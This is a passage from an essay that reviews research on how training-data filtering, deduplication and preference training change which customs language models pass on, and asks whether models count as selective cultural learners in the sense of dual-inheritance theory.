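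Links between pages come closer to prestige than similarity does, because a link shows someone's attention. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a score based on links. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and averaged their results over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The PageRank filter lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1, while the best filter, which looked only at the text, raised it to 30.2. Favoring well-connected pages therefore did not help, though the 1.4-point drop may be partly chance, since the researchers could not fully measure how much results vary between runs.

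### Scoring the page itself

Current open recipes mostly select pages by their content. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and kept pages that got at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the filtered dataset answered 37% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, compared with 33% when trained on the unfiltered version. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

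Li and colleagues' best filter keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble answers to questions. Their examples of good text were synthetic responses to instructions and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, such examples contain little encyclopedic or book-style prose. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pages scored 41.0, compared with 37.5 when the examples were reference texts like GPT-3's and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia alone. Reddit votes still have some influence, because they helped pick the examples the filter learned from.

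Both filters act like a content bias, since their scores depend on the text and not on who wrote it or how many people agree with it. But a learner with a content bias chooses between variants, such as noon and evening meals, whereas a filter chooses whole pages, along with whatever customs they mention. Penedo and colleagues found that their filter increased the share of pages on education, history and politics and reduced the share on business, entertainment and travel. If travel pages mostly describe noon meals and history pages mostly describe evening ones, the filter will favour evening meals even though mealtimes have no effect on a page's score. Training on the filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, also made the model better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts and a set of tweets that includes African American English.

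Later developers have used and adapted these recipes. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% Li and colleagues' dataset, chosen because each did better on different benchmarks, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. Stricter filtering is not always better. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) extended model-based scoring to many languages, and its Spanish version kept over 9% more tokens than an existing rule-based filter while giving better results.

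For German, however, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered set beat one pass over a larger, less filtered one. Models were still improving after seven passes. By then, a model has seen each mention of a custom in the small set seven times because developers chose to repeat the data, however many people follow the custom. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) is less favourable to small sets, which lack variety, and attributes most of the value of filtering to removing bad text. These studies judge data mainly by benchmark scores, which would not reveal that a custom had become rarer.

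### Whose writing gets through

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles tended to score higher if they came from larger schools, from cities, or from areas with expensive homes and many graduates. Each effect was modest. For example, the average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, these characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

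An article's subject affected its score more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Prestige bias can help human learners when prestigious sources are more accurate, and favouring educated writers might be justified for the same reason. But Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter's scores did not differ significantly between news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and those they rated as unreliable. The filter had learned the style of prestigious publications, which was no guide to accuracy. This finding may not apply to FineWeb-Edu, whose developers told Llama 3 to focus on knowledge suited to schoolchildren.

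### Deleting copies

Developers also remove repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web dataset. One of their two methods cut any passage of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere, and the other removed nearly identical documents.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and had them generate text without a prompt. With the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were part of long passages copied from the training data. Either method of removing repeated text reduced this to less than 0.2%, and made the models little or no worse at predicting other text. Removing repeated text matters because models reproduce repeated strings far more often than their frequency would suggest.

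Deduplication also discards information about popularity. If 200 newspapers print the same agency report, 200 editors have chosen it, but after deduplication it counts only as much as a report that one paper printed. The same happens to an admired chef's advice to eat at noon if a thousand pages quote it word for word. Paraphrases still count, because the software looks for matching text. Removing copies is reasonable when a learner wants to know whether the advice is good, since copies add no independent evidence, but it also removes some evidence of what people admire.

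Deduplication therefore resembles a rarity bias, but it applies to exact wording, not to customs. Many copies do not reflect anyone's approval. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-identical text was computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in details like places and dates. They also warned that attributions often recur across documents, so deduplication may remove the attribution and leave the claim. A model would then have fewer chances to learn who said what.

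Penedo and colleagues found that repetition can be a sign of quality. They had 96 snapshots of the web from different times, and at first kept only one copy of each page across all of them, starting with the newest. In a snapshot from 2013, this removed 90% of the text. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the remaining 10%, which had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that stay online for years may be better than those that disappear. The researchers then removed copies only within each snapshot, so a long-lived page can appear in FineWeb many times.

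### Rewarding some answers over others

Preference training usually combines a reward for answers that raters like with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, set out what this objective would produce if training worked perfectly:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. No finite reward can raise an answer's probability if the original model assigned it zero, so preference training selects among answers that the model can already produce. For two customs, the formula is the same as the earlier rule for a content bias, with exp(reward difference / β) replacing the factor of 1.5.

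Human learners choose customs according to their own content biases, but preference training applies the biases of raters, who may want an assistant to give answers they would not give themselves. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect with answers people had written and voted on in online forums. Models trained with more weight on popular answers were worse at predicting unseen human answers than models trained with equal weights. Putting more weight on unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random also made the predictions worse. Unequal weighting was enough to make the models less like the people who wrote the answers, regardless of what the raters preferred.

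Raters also seem to have a taste that favours majorities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text and that this is a major cause of repetitive chatbots. They used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability. If the reward includes this preference, with strength α, the result becomes:

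new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When two answers are equally good, this has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that training builds the effect into the weights. Raters produce a conformist shift without knowing how many people hold each view. But the researchers matched the answers only for correctness, so some of the more typical ones may have been more helpful because they were clearer.

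Preference training can turn a split between answers into near-unanimity even if raters don't favor typical answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the standard method can do this even when the reward represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Suppose raters prefer noon in 60% of comparisons and the pretrained model also gives it a probability of 60%. In the usual model of preferences, the reward difference is ln 1.5. Training then raises the probability of noon to 69% with β at 1, and to 99% with β at 0.1.

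### How much variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of Olmo 3's answers at each stage of training. Olmo 3 is an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3's "Think" version reasons before it answers, and its "Instruct" version answers directly. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's variety.

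| Version | After demonstrations | Change from preference pairs | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Training on demonstrations caused most of the loss of variety, particularly in the Think version, whose demonstrations all came from two other language models. The human equivalent would be a pupil with only two teachers. The Instruct version started from the Think version as it was after training on demonstrations. It regained some variety through further demonstrations from more sources, then lost much of it during preference training.

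Some of the lost variety consisted of incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions, so the model had also lost valid alternatives.

Preference training can have a larger effect elsewhere. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports results for models that learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. The news summaries had a variety score of 0.46 after training on demonstrations alone and 0.21 to 0.41 after five kinds of preference training. When the developers used demonstrations from the news articles instead, every method scored about 0.30, including demonstrations alone.

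Some evidence also counts against a general collapse in variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only outputs that met a quality standard, such as programs that ran without errors. By this measure, preference-trained models produced more variety than pretrained ones. Their good programs were more alike, but they wrote so many more of them that the total variety was higher. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can also be more varied than the human text they should match, and that training on demonstrations can correct both too little and too much variety.

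A model does not necessarily lose the answers it stops giving. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with an ordinary request. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changing how a model is used cannot by itself restore variety, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning. A chatbot that always recommends lunch at noon may therefore still be able to list evening meals and estimate how common they are.

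### From 60% to 36%

This example uses invented numbers to show how these steps combine. Suppose that 10,000 people each write one web page that mentions when they eat their main meal, and that 6,000 eat it at noon and 4,000 in the evening. Other websites copy one of the noon pages 1,000 times. The evening pages are more often written in a style that a quality filter scores highly, so the filter keeps 20% of them but only 10% of the original noon pages. The copied page and its copies all pass the filter, and deduplication then deletes the copies.

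| Stage | Noon pages | Evening pages | Share for noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| The web, including copies | 7,000 | 4,000 | 64% |
| After the quality filter | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| After deduplication | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| Pretrained model that matches frequencies | – | – | 43% |
| After preference training with γ = 2 | – | – | 36% |

The filter favours people who eat in the evening, but this effect is visible only after the copies of the popular page are removed. In the last step, raters have no opinion about mealtimes but favour typical text. Evening meals are now typical, so the odds of 600 to 800 become 600² to 800², or 36% to 64%.

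If the raters' preference for noon meals also multiplied the odds of that answer by 8/3, the chatbot would answer "noon" 60% of the time. A researcher who compared this with the population would find an exact match and might conclude that no selection had occurred, even though the filter, the deduplication and the raters had each changed the figure.

### The model and its makers

In this example, the pretrained model copies its training text without bias. Compared with the people who wrote the pages, the finished chatbot seems to have a strong rarity bias, since it turned a 60% majority into a 36% minority. Both descriptions are correct because they assume copying from different populations.

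Other people also select what human learners see. Schools choose textbooks, for example, and it would be odd to call the curriculum a bias of the child. But a child can ignore the textbook and ask a friend, while a model in pretraining has only the text its makers select. It makes sense to treat the model alone as the learner when predicting what pretraining will do with a given body of text. It is better to consider the model and its makers together when explaining why a chatbot passes on one custom more than another, because the model's own learning accounts for only part of the result.

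These makers do not share one set of preferences, and no one in the example chose evening meals. Developers pick filters mostly by trial and error, as Li and colleagues did in 416 baseline experiments, and keep whatever raises benchmark scores. Reddit users who voted on explanations did not know they were helping to define good training text. Earlier models also affect the selection. FineWeb-Edu's developers used Llama 3 to decide which pages counted as educational, so anyone who trains on that dataset inherits some of the choices Meta made about Llama 3's training text, which Meta has not released.

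## Whether a language model counts as a cultural learner

If developers, raters and web users do most of the selecting, the model itself may only copy what they give it. A short argument reaches this conclusion without any experiments:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for matching the next token.
2. A system with this reward does not prefer any variant beyond its frequency in the text.
3. Cultural learning requires such preferences.
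4. Therefore, a language model is not a cultural learner.

Each premise of this copier argument is partly right, but none of them holds as it stands.

### Where the copier argument goes wrong

The first premise describes the pretraining loss correctly, but predicting text well may require a model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, as in the example of the travel guide and the gossip site. The premise also leaves out post-training, which adds other rewards, so the argument applies at most to models that have only been pretrained.

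An ideal forecaster would favour answers only according to their frequency in the training text, but real models lose rare facts. Krestnikov's largest models also somewhat favoured correct answers over equally common random errors. Most prompts never appear word for word in the training text, so the model has no exact frequency to match. Its answer depends on which texts it generalises from, and it may generalise from some more readily than others.

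Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained pretrained models on conflicting facts. The models learned faster from formal text and from text with few spelling errors, and they favoured the claims in such text when texts disagreed. This preference was more evident in larger models. The researchers attributed it to models favouring features that marked a text as consistent with most of the other data. They could create new preferences and remove old ones by changing how consistent the texts with a given feature were with the rest of the data.

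The third premise conflicts with dual-inheritance theory, which counts unbiased transmission as cultural learning. The argument therefore shows at most that a pretrained model is not a *selective* cultural learner. However, even an ideal frequency matcher differs from the theory's unbiased learner, because it in effect copies a random sentence rather than a random person.

### Four tests of selective learning

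Dual-inheritance theory has no official checklist for deciding whether a machine learns selectively, but its definitions suggest four tests:

- **Departure from frequency.** The learner adopts some variants more often than their share of what it observes.
- **Facts about people.** The learner responds to facts such as how many people hold a variant or how others treat them, and not only to features of the text, such as repetition.
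- **Selection during learning.** The preference affects what the learner acquires and keeps, and not only how it answers a question.
- **Extension to new cases.** The preference carries over to people and tasks that the learner has not met before.

A model could pass some of these tests by matching frequencies alone. Many texts describe patients who trust doctors, so a model that continues such text accurately will produce answers that agree with a doctor in a prompt, even one it has never read about. People may also learn their preferences for certain demonstrators, so a model can still count as a cultural learner if it acquired this habit from text. But people's preferences affect which customs they adopt, whereas a model's answers can agree with doctors even if it learned doctors' claims no better than other people's during training.

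People do not pass every test easily either. In Chudek and colleagues' second study, children preferred an adult whom others had watched, but they did not extend that preference to another domain. It would therefore be unreasonable to require a model's preferences to extend to every kind of task.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags nearly passes. It meets the tests of departure from frequency, selection during learning and, within one kind of task, extension to new cases. But the model responded to how often each tag had agreed with other text, not to any fact about people. The preference that Li, Cao and colleagues found has the same limitation, because formality and spelling are features of the text, though they may indicate something about the author.

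Models can also attend to irrelevant features when they choose whom to learn from. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents could look at their peers' work and copy skills from them. Both models directed much of their attention to the peers listed first, in both early and later rounds. List position would not help an agent find skilled or popular peers unless the order reflected skill or popularity.

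### A thousand copies against a thousand authors

A thought experiment can distinguish more sharply between learning from people and learning from text. Suppose one author's sentence that a village eats its main meal at noon appears a thousand times in the training text, while a thousand other authors each write once that the village eats it in the evening. In a second case, a historian of the village says noon and a passing tourist says evening, and other writers quote each of them 500 times. The table shows how likely different learners are to believe that the village eats at noon.

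| Learner | One author a thousand times (noon) against a thousand authors once (evening) | Historian (noon) and tourist (evening), quoted equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequency of sentences | 50% | 50% |
| Copies a random person | 0.1% | 50% |
| Conformist | Below 0.1% | 50% |
| Favours people with expertise | Depends on who the authors are | Above 50% |

In the first case, even a learner with no bias nearly always chooses evening, as long as it counts people. A pretrained model could do the same if the pages named their authors. Its loss would be lowest if it predicted noon after the prolific author's name and evening after any other, so it would also predict evening after an unfamiliar name. If the pages did not name their authors, only the wording would distinguish a thousand sentences by one person from one sentence each by a thousand people.

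Differences in wording could confound this experiment. A thousand authors would phrase the claim in many ways, and that variety might help a model learn it. Exact copies also have an advantage, because models reproduce repeated strings disproportionately often. To control for wording, a researcher could have the single author write a thousand differently worded sentences and sign each one. If the model still treated that author like a thousand people, it would be responding to the number of sentences rather than the number of authors.

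Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that models reading a prompt mostly count how often text appears rather than how many people wrote it, because one user's repeated table had almost as much effect as tables from two users. Developers can limit the effect of repetition in pretraining by removing exact copies from the data. The prolific author then has one sentence against a thousand, and a model that matches frequencies gives noon a probability of 0.1%, the same as a learner who copies a random person. In this case the software that removes the copies corrects for the repetition, not the model, and it would also remove one copy of a sentence that two people had written independently.

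### A historian and a tourist

The number of quotations is no reason to prefer either the historian or the tourist. But suppose historians are as reliable as the travel guide in the earlier example (90%), tourists are only as reliable as the gossip site (50%), and noon and evening are again equally common. If their errors are independent, the odds for the historian's claim are (0.9 × 0.5) to (0.1 × 0.5), or 9 to 1. A model that used this record to predict other documents about the village would give noon a probability of 90%.

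If the 1,000 quotations are all that anyone has written about the village, the loss does not directly reward favouring the historian. A model could still favour the historian because of what it had learned from other villages, as happened with the random tags. A researcher could test for such learning by training a model on equal numbers of quotations from a new historian and a new tourist, then asking about the village without naming either. If the question named the historian, the model could answer by recalling what the historian had said.

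Trained language models favour claims that a prompt attributes to experts, but this preference is in how they use the prompt rather than in how they learn during pretraining. Even a preference for historians learned in pretraining would count as prestige bias only if it came from the respect writers show historians and not from the historians' track record.

### A preference for the chosen currency

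A learner who responds to people must also interpret what they do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, use reports of human choices. They told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value but that people tended to treat them differently. They ran 100 separate sessions for each model in each condition.

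In the first study, the prompt described people preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and gave three similar examples. People who choose this way must value a Tenit more than a Tana. The models then chose between a guaranteed payment in one of the currencies and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. In half the sessions, the researchers swapped the currencies.

Both models preferred a guaranteed payment in the currency that people favoured. When the payment was 10, equal to the value of the lottery, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the favoured currency but not in the other. When it was 5, half the value of the lottery, 17.0% did. The models thus followed the human preference less often when doing so meant giving up money, but they still followed it in some cases.

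This can be reasonable, since people may have had some unknown reason for preferring one currency. The second study removed that excuse by changing the reported choices. People now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone who valued the two equally would also do. If *v* stands for value, the choice shows only that:

12 *v*(Tenit) > 11 *v*(Tana)

People could value a Tana slightly more than a Tenit, but not at more than 1.09 Tenits. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as in the first study. The effect size was 0.72 standard deviations. For the first study, the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.82. GPT-4o's explanations in every session included the inference that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

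This is good evidence that the models responded to the choice without inferring what it revealed. But the prompt described people treating the currencies differently, and a reader might assume the examples illustrated a preference. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show that people would avoid the mistake.

### Small samples and labelled biases

Yechiam and Tarabeih next described an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject bets on a fair coin. Each bet offered a gain of $6 or a loss of $2 to $7. One version of the prompt described people as loss averse, meaning that they gave losses more weight than equal gains, and the other described them as gain seeking. The researchers also varied the stated number of participants, which was either 10,583 or 43.

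The models then decided whether to accept the same bets. The table gives their average loss aversion (λ), the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A λ of 1 means losses and gains have equal weight.

| Reported human behaviour | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | GPT-4o, 43 people | Qwen2.5, 10,583 people | Qwen2.5, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

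The reported behaviour clearly changed the models' choices, but the size of the sample made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, because a small sample may not represent the population. In the loss-averse version, for example, 60% of participants rejected the bet with a loss of $5. If the population were evenly divided, a sample of 43 people would still show a majority at least that large for rejecting the bet about 11% of the time.

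However, 75% of participants rejected the bet with equal gains and losses. Even with only 43 people, that would be very unlikely if the population were evenly divided. A careful reader should therefore have learned something from the small sample, though less than from the large one. The result shows that the models neglected sample size, but it does not show that they should have ignored the report.

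In the last studies, the models read the abstract of one of three real reviews of loss aversion, which reported average values of λ of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The review with the highest value also labelled the human tendency a bias by describing it as disproportionate. After reading this abstract, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79, compared with 1.04 after the abstract with the lowest value and 1.09 with no abstract. It accepted about twice as many bets after the lowest-value abstract as after the highest-value one.

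The effect on Qwen2.5 was much smaller, with values of 1.17 and 1.05 for the same two abstracts. When GPT-4o read the full papers, the values were 1.52 and 1.08. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about human biases could therefore become self-fulfilling prophecies when models read them.

The instruction to answer "using only the information provided below" weakens this conclusion. A model given only a paper on how people treat losses could interpret this as a request to answer as those people would, and the label would then give it no reason to change its answer. It would be fairer to ask for the model's own decision and let it use information from outside the prompt.

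GPT-4o's choices also depended on whether it answered the bets one at a time or all at once. When it answered them all at once in a further experiment, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only when gains and losses were equal and following people therefore did not conflict with the expected value. GPT-4o could combine the report with the odds, but it did so better when it considered the bets together.

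These experiments show that the preference also appears with invented people and currencies, so exact frequencies in the training text cannot explain it. The experiments provide less evidence about what models acquire from people during training, because each session started fresh and the weights did not change.

### Learners or technologies

Some researchers would reject the question of whether models learn as people do. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that models are "cultural technologies" that help people transmit culture, and that debates about whether models are intelligent agents overlook this. They argue that models are powerful imitators, but that children are still better at innovation. After comparing models with children on designing new tools and discovering unfamiliar causes, they suggest that machines may need more than large amounts of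 text and images to match a child.

Innovation matters for culture because someone has to invent the practices that others copy. But it is separate from selective copying, since a person who invents nothing can still choose carefully whom to imitate. AI systems built on language models have since proved theorems, so the comparison with children does not set a lasting limit. However, those systems use training and search beyond the prediction of human text, so their results do not settle what pretraining alone can achieve.

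*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) develops the technology view further by comparing models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a model summarises what many writers have written. Both summaries lose information. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers.

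Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another. Culture always passes through some external form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and language models change this step, as printing did. On this view, the user is the cultural learner. A chatbot can serve as a demonstrator, as Brinkmann and colleagues suggest, without being a learner, just as someone can learn to cook from a cookbook.

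A language model could favour some cultural variants over others whether it counts as a cultural learner or only as a technology, because such selectivity does not require desires. A search engine that ranks pages by their links, for example, may affect culture much as prestige bias does. Supporters and critics of the technology view can therefore use the same tests of selectivity.

The view does lead to a prediction about which customs survive. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data, which could make culture more uniform. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the point in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A statistical model trained for good average performance, they explain, gives up some accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones, which disadvantages small groups and people who appear little in the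 data.

A language model has to trade off rare customs against common ones only if it lacks the capacity to store them all, and losing rare customs because of limited capacity is not conformity.

Guilbeault and colleagues also prefer to treat AI systems as a distinct cultural technology rather than as humanlike minds. They acknowledge some tension between using models to measure a culture and treating the same models as new actors that change it. For instance, an agent that writes software chooses between programming styles, and other programmers may copy what it wrote. The model is then using a style as well as storing how common it is, even if it learned that style only by predicting code.

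### Wanting to imitate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that language models and people imitate through different mechanisms. He writes that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If a model observes that the next letter in some context is "a", the update makes it more likely to output "a" in that context. Nothing comparable happens in people, because the brain predicts how other people's actions will look and sound but has to send commands to its own muscles to act.

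According to Byrnes, people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and this motivation ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. They therefore do not copy everything they observe. People become more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. A person can also see someone in a queue and learn that queueing leads to ice cream, without wanting to join the queue.

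Byrnes estimates that 99% of the explanation for current models' competent behaviour is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. In a partly invented example, a model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain difficult proof before training. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, feedback from people or other models to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase.

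He cautions that models may generalise differently from people, that their training text includes fiction and lists of data, and that reinforcement learning could eventually matter much more. The example is therefore not a measurement of today's models, which have gone through more reinforcement learning than those he had in mind.

The contrast with human motivation accurately describes the pretraining objective, but it does not imply that every observation has the same effect. The experiments with tags and formal text show that the source can change how much a model learns from a sentence. They do not show the reversal in the skateboarding example, where seeing someone do something makes the observer less likely to do it. A model's accuracy did fall when a prompt included a medical student's endorsement of the correct answer, which is closer to a reversal, but that model was an already trained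 assistant choosing an answer rather than learning from text.

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that people form their values by principles not very different from those behind deep learning. If so, a language model's lack of a built-in drive to imitate may matter less, because people could also acquire their preferences for certain demonstrators through general learning. The evidence that people learn to copy majorities through rewards fits this view, though it concerns learning from rewards, not from predicting text.

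*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) accepts a more limited similarity, that earlier input shapes later output in both human speakers and language models. But a person acquires language in a particular place, adjusts to the people they talk to and learns how others judge certain ways of speaking. A model's training text combines writing from many places and fields. This difference is particularly relevant to prestige, because a speaker may gain acceptance by copying a respected accent, whereas a pretrained model receives no such reward.

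A further objection, made in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that a system can simulate people without becoming like them. A model that predicts how a conformist will act may therefore have no conformist tendency of its own. The distinction is useful, but a cultural learner does not need a human mind. Under dual-inheritance theory, what matters is which variants the learner adopts and passes on.

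### Copying can pass on more than behaviour

A learner also doesn't have to work out what a demonstrator thinks. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) simulated learners searching for rewards on a grid of 100 squares. Some learners could see an expert during the first ten rounds, and all of them searched alone for the next ten. None of them tried to infer the expert's goals or beliefs.

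One group of learners tended to move towards the expert, and another gave a bonus to the actions it saw the expert take. Both groups collected more rewards than solitary learners while the expert was there. Some learners built an internal map of which moves led where, and those who had watched the expert ended up with maps closer to the expert's. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the learners with maps recovered.

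Learners without a map who had relied on moving towards the expert did badly once the expert left, even worse than similar learners who had always been alone. So copying passed on flexible knowledge only when the learners could combine it with their own experience. This result weakens the objection that a model cannot learn culture because it merely imitates. But pretraining may work differently, since these learners moved around and received rewards, while a model in pretraining only predicts text.

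### An agent that learned to follow an expert

Machines can also learn to imitate through reward, as Byrnes says people do. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an agent at Google DeepMind to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order in simulated three-dimensional landscapes. The agent gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each wrong sphere. With five spheres, a random guess at the order had a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

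During training, a scripted expert that knew the order sometimes appeared and sometimes left partway through. The agent received no reward for imitation itself, but following the expert helped it score points. An extra training task, predicting where the expert was, made the agent pay attention to the expert. The agent learned nothing useful if it lacked this task, a memory or an expert.

The researchers measured cultural transmission by comparing the agent's scores with and without help:

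CT = ½ × (*A*full − *A*solo) / *E* + ½ × (*A*half − *A*solo) / *E*

Here *E* is the expert's score, and the three *A* values are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout, never appears or leaves halfway. The measure is about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert, about 0.75 for one that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves, and about 1 for one that follows perfectly and remembers the route.

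In a simple world, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember what the expert did. Eventually it learned to find the order of the spheres by trial and error and no longer needed the expert. An agent trained without an expert never learned to do this and avoided the spheres. For harder landscapes, the researchers increased the difficulty gradually so that the agent kept learning from the expert.

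The resulting agent could follow demonstrations in landscapes it had never seen, including some outside the training range, and could repeat the route long after the expert had gone. It also learned from a human player, though the researchers tested only one, a member of their team. The agent's weights stayed fixed throughout, and it stored the route in its memory instead. A language model can also use a demonstration in its prompt without changing its weights, but the demonstration stays there while the model answers, whereas the agent had to remember the route after the expert left.

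To check that the agent was copying, the researchers had the expert visit the spheres in either of two equally good directions. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed correctly followed the direction the expert had taken. This is strong evidence of imitation but not of selectivity, since an unbiased learner with only one demonstrator would do the same.

The agent followed an expert who took a wrong route, and it kept taking that route after the expert left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which nearly every expert had been right. They suggest training with experts that vary in quality and goals, so that the agent would learn whom to copy and when to explore alone.

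Learning from rewards was therefore not enough to make this agent selective, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models favoured a reliable tag even though they learned by prediction. Unlike the agent, those models were trained on both reliable and unreliable sources.

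## What the comparison implies for norms learned from text

Selective copying helps individual learners, and dual-inheritance theorists also use it to explain why people cooperate with strangers in large societies. Their explanation requires competing groups with different norms. A language model learns from the writing of many groups but belongs to none of them, so it could learn what their norms are without acquiring whatever makes people follow them.

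### How copying can favour cooperation

Cooperation is hard to explain because, within any group, people who share the benefits without contributing do better than those who contribute. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, uses an equation that splits the change in a behaviour's frequency into two parts. In words, it is:

change ∝ (effect of cooperation on a group's success × variance between groups) + (effect on an individual's success within the group × average variance within groups)

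For cooperation, the first effect is positive and the second is negative. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, the first effect is +2, and the second effect is −1.

| Share who cooperate in each group | Variance between groups | Average variance within groups | Net effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
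| 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | +0.23 |

Half of all people cooperate in every row of the table, but cooperation spreads only if the groups differ enough from each other and the members of each group are similar enough. Migration soon removes genetic differences between groups, but conformity can preserve cultural differences, as it did in Henrich and Boyd's simulations. Henrich argues that prestige bias has a similar effect when people copy successful individuals who share their dialect or dress. Estimates based on the World Values Survey, a survey of people's beliefs in many countries, suggest that neighbouring groups differ about ten times as much culturally as genetically.

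Henrich thinks conformity is too weak to sustain cooperation that requires personal sacrifice, but that it can sustain punishment. If nearly everyone cooperates and punishes shirkers, shirkers end up worse off. Someone who cooperates but never punishes has only a slight advantage over those who punish, because there is rarely anyone to punish, so even a slight tendency to copy the majority can keep people punishing. If that tendency is too weak, the same reasoning applies to punishing those who fail to punish, which people need to do even less often.

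Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, cooperative or not. Competition between groups then affects which norms spread, because a group may grow faster than its neighbours, defeat them, or do so well that they imitate it. Researchers estimated from data on farming groups in New Guinea that a norm could take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the defeat and dispersal of groups that lacked it.

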